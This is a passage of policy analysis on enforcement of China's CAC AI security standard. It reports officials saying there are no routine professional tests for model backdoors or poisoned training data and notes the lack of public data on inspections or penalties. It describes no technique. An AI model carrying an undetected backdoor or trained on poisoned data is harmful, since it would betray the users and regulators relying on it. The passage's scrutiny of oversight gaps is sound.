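The best evidence of a gap comes from the CAC's own staff. Since November 2025, the standard has required regular security audits of software components and regular inspections of models for backdoors. Ten months later, Wang Zhiwei of the Data and Technology Support Center said China still lacked routine professional tests for backdoors, as well as tests for poisoned training data. Companies may be carrying out some of these checks themselves, but without professional tests, regulators would struggle to verify their reports.

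Li Yangchun described spot checks to CCTV News, but neither Li nor Wang said how many services regulators had inspected, how many had failed or whether any company had paid a penalty. That information would be the most useful evidence on enforcement. The filing procedure is a plausible reason for companies to follow the standard at launch, but without that evidence there is much less reason to assume that they keep following it afterwards.
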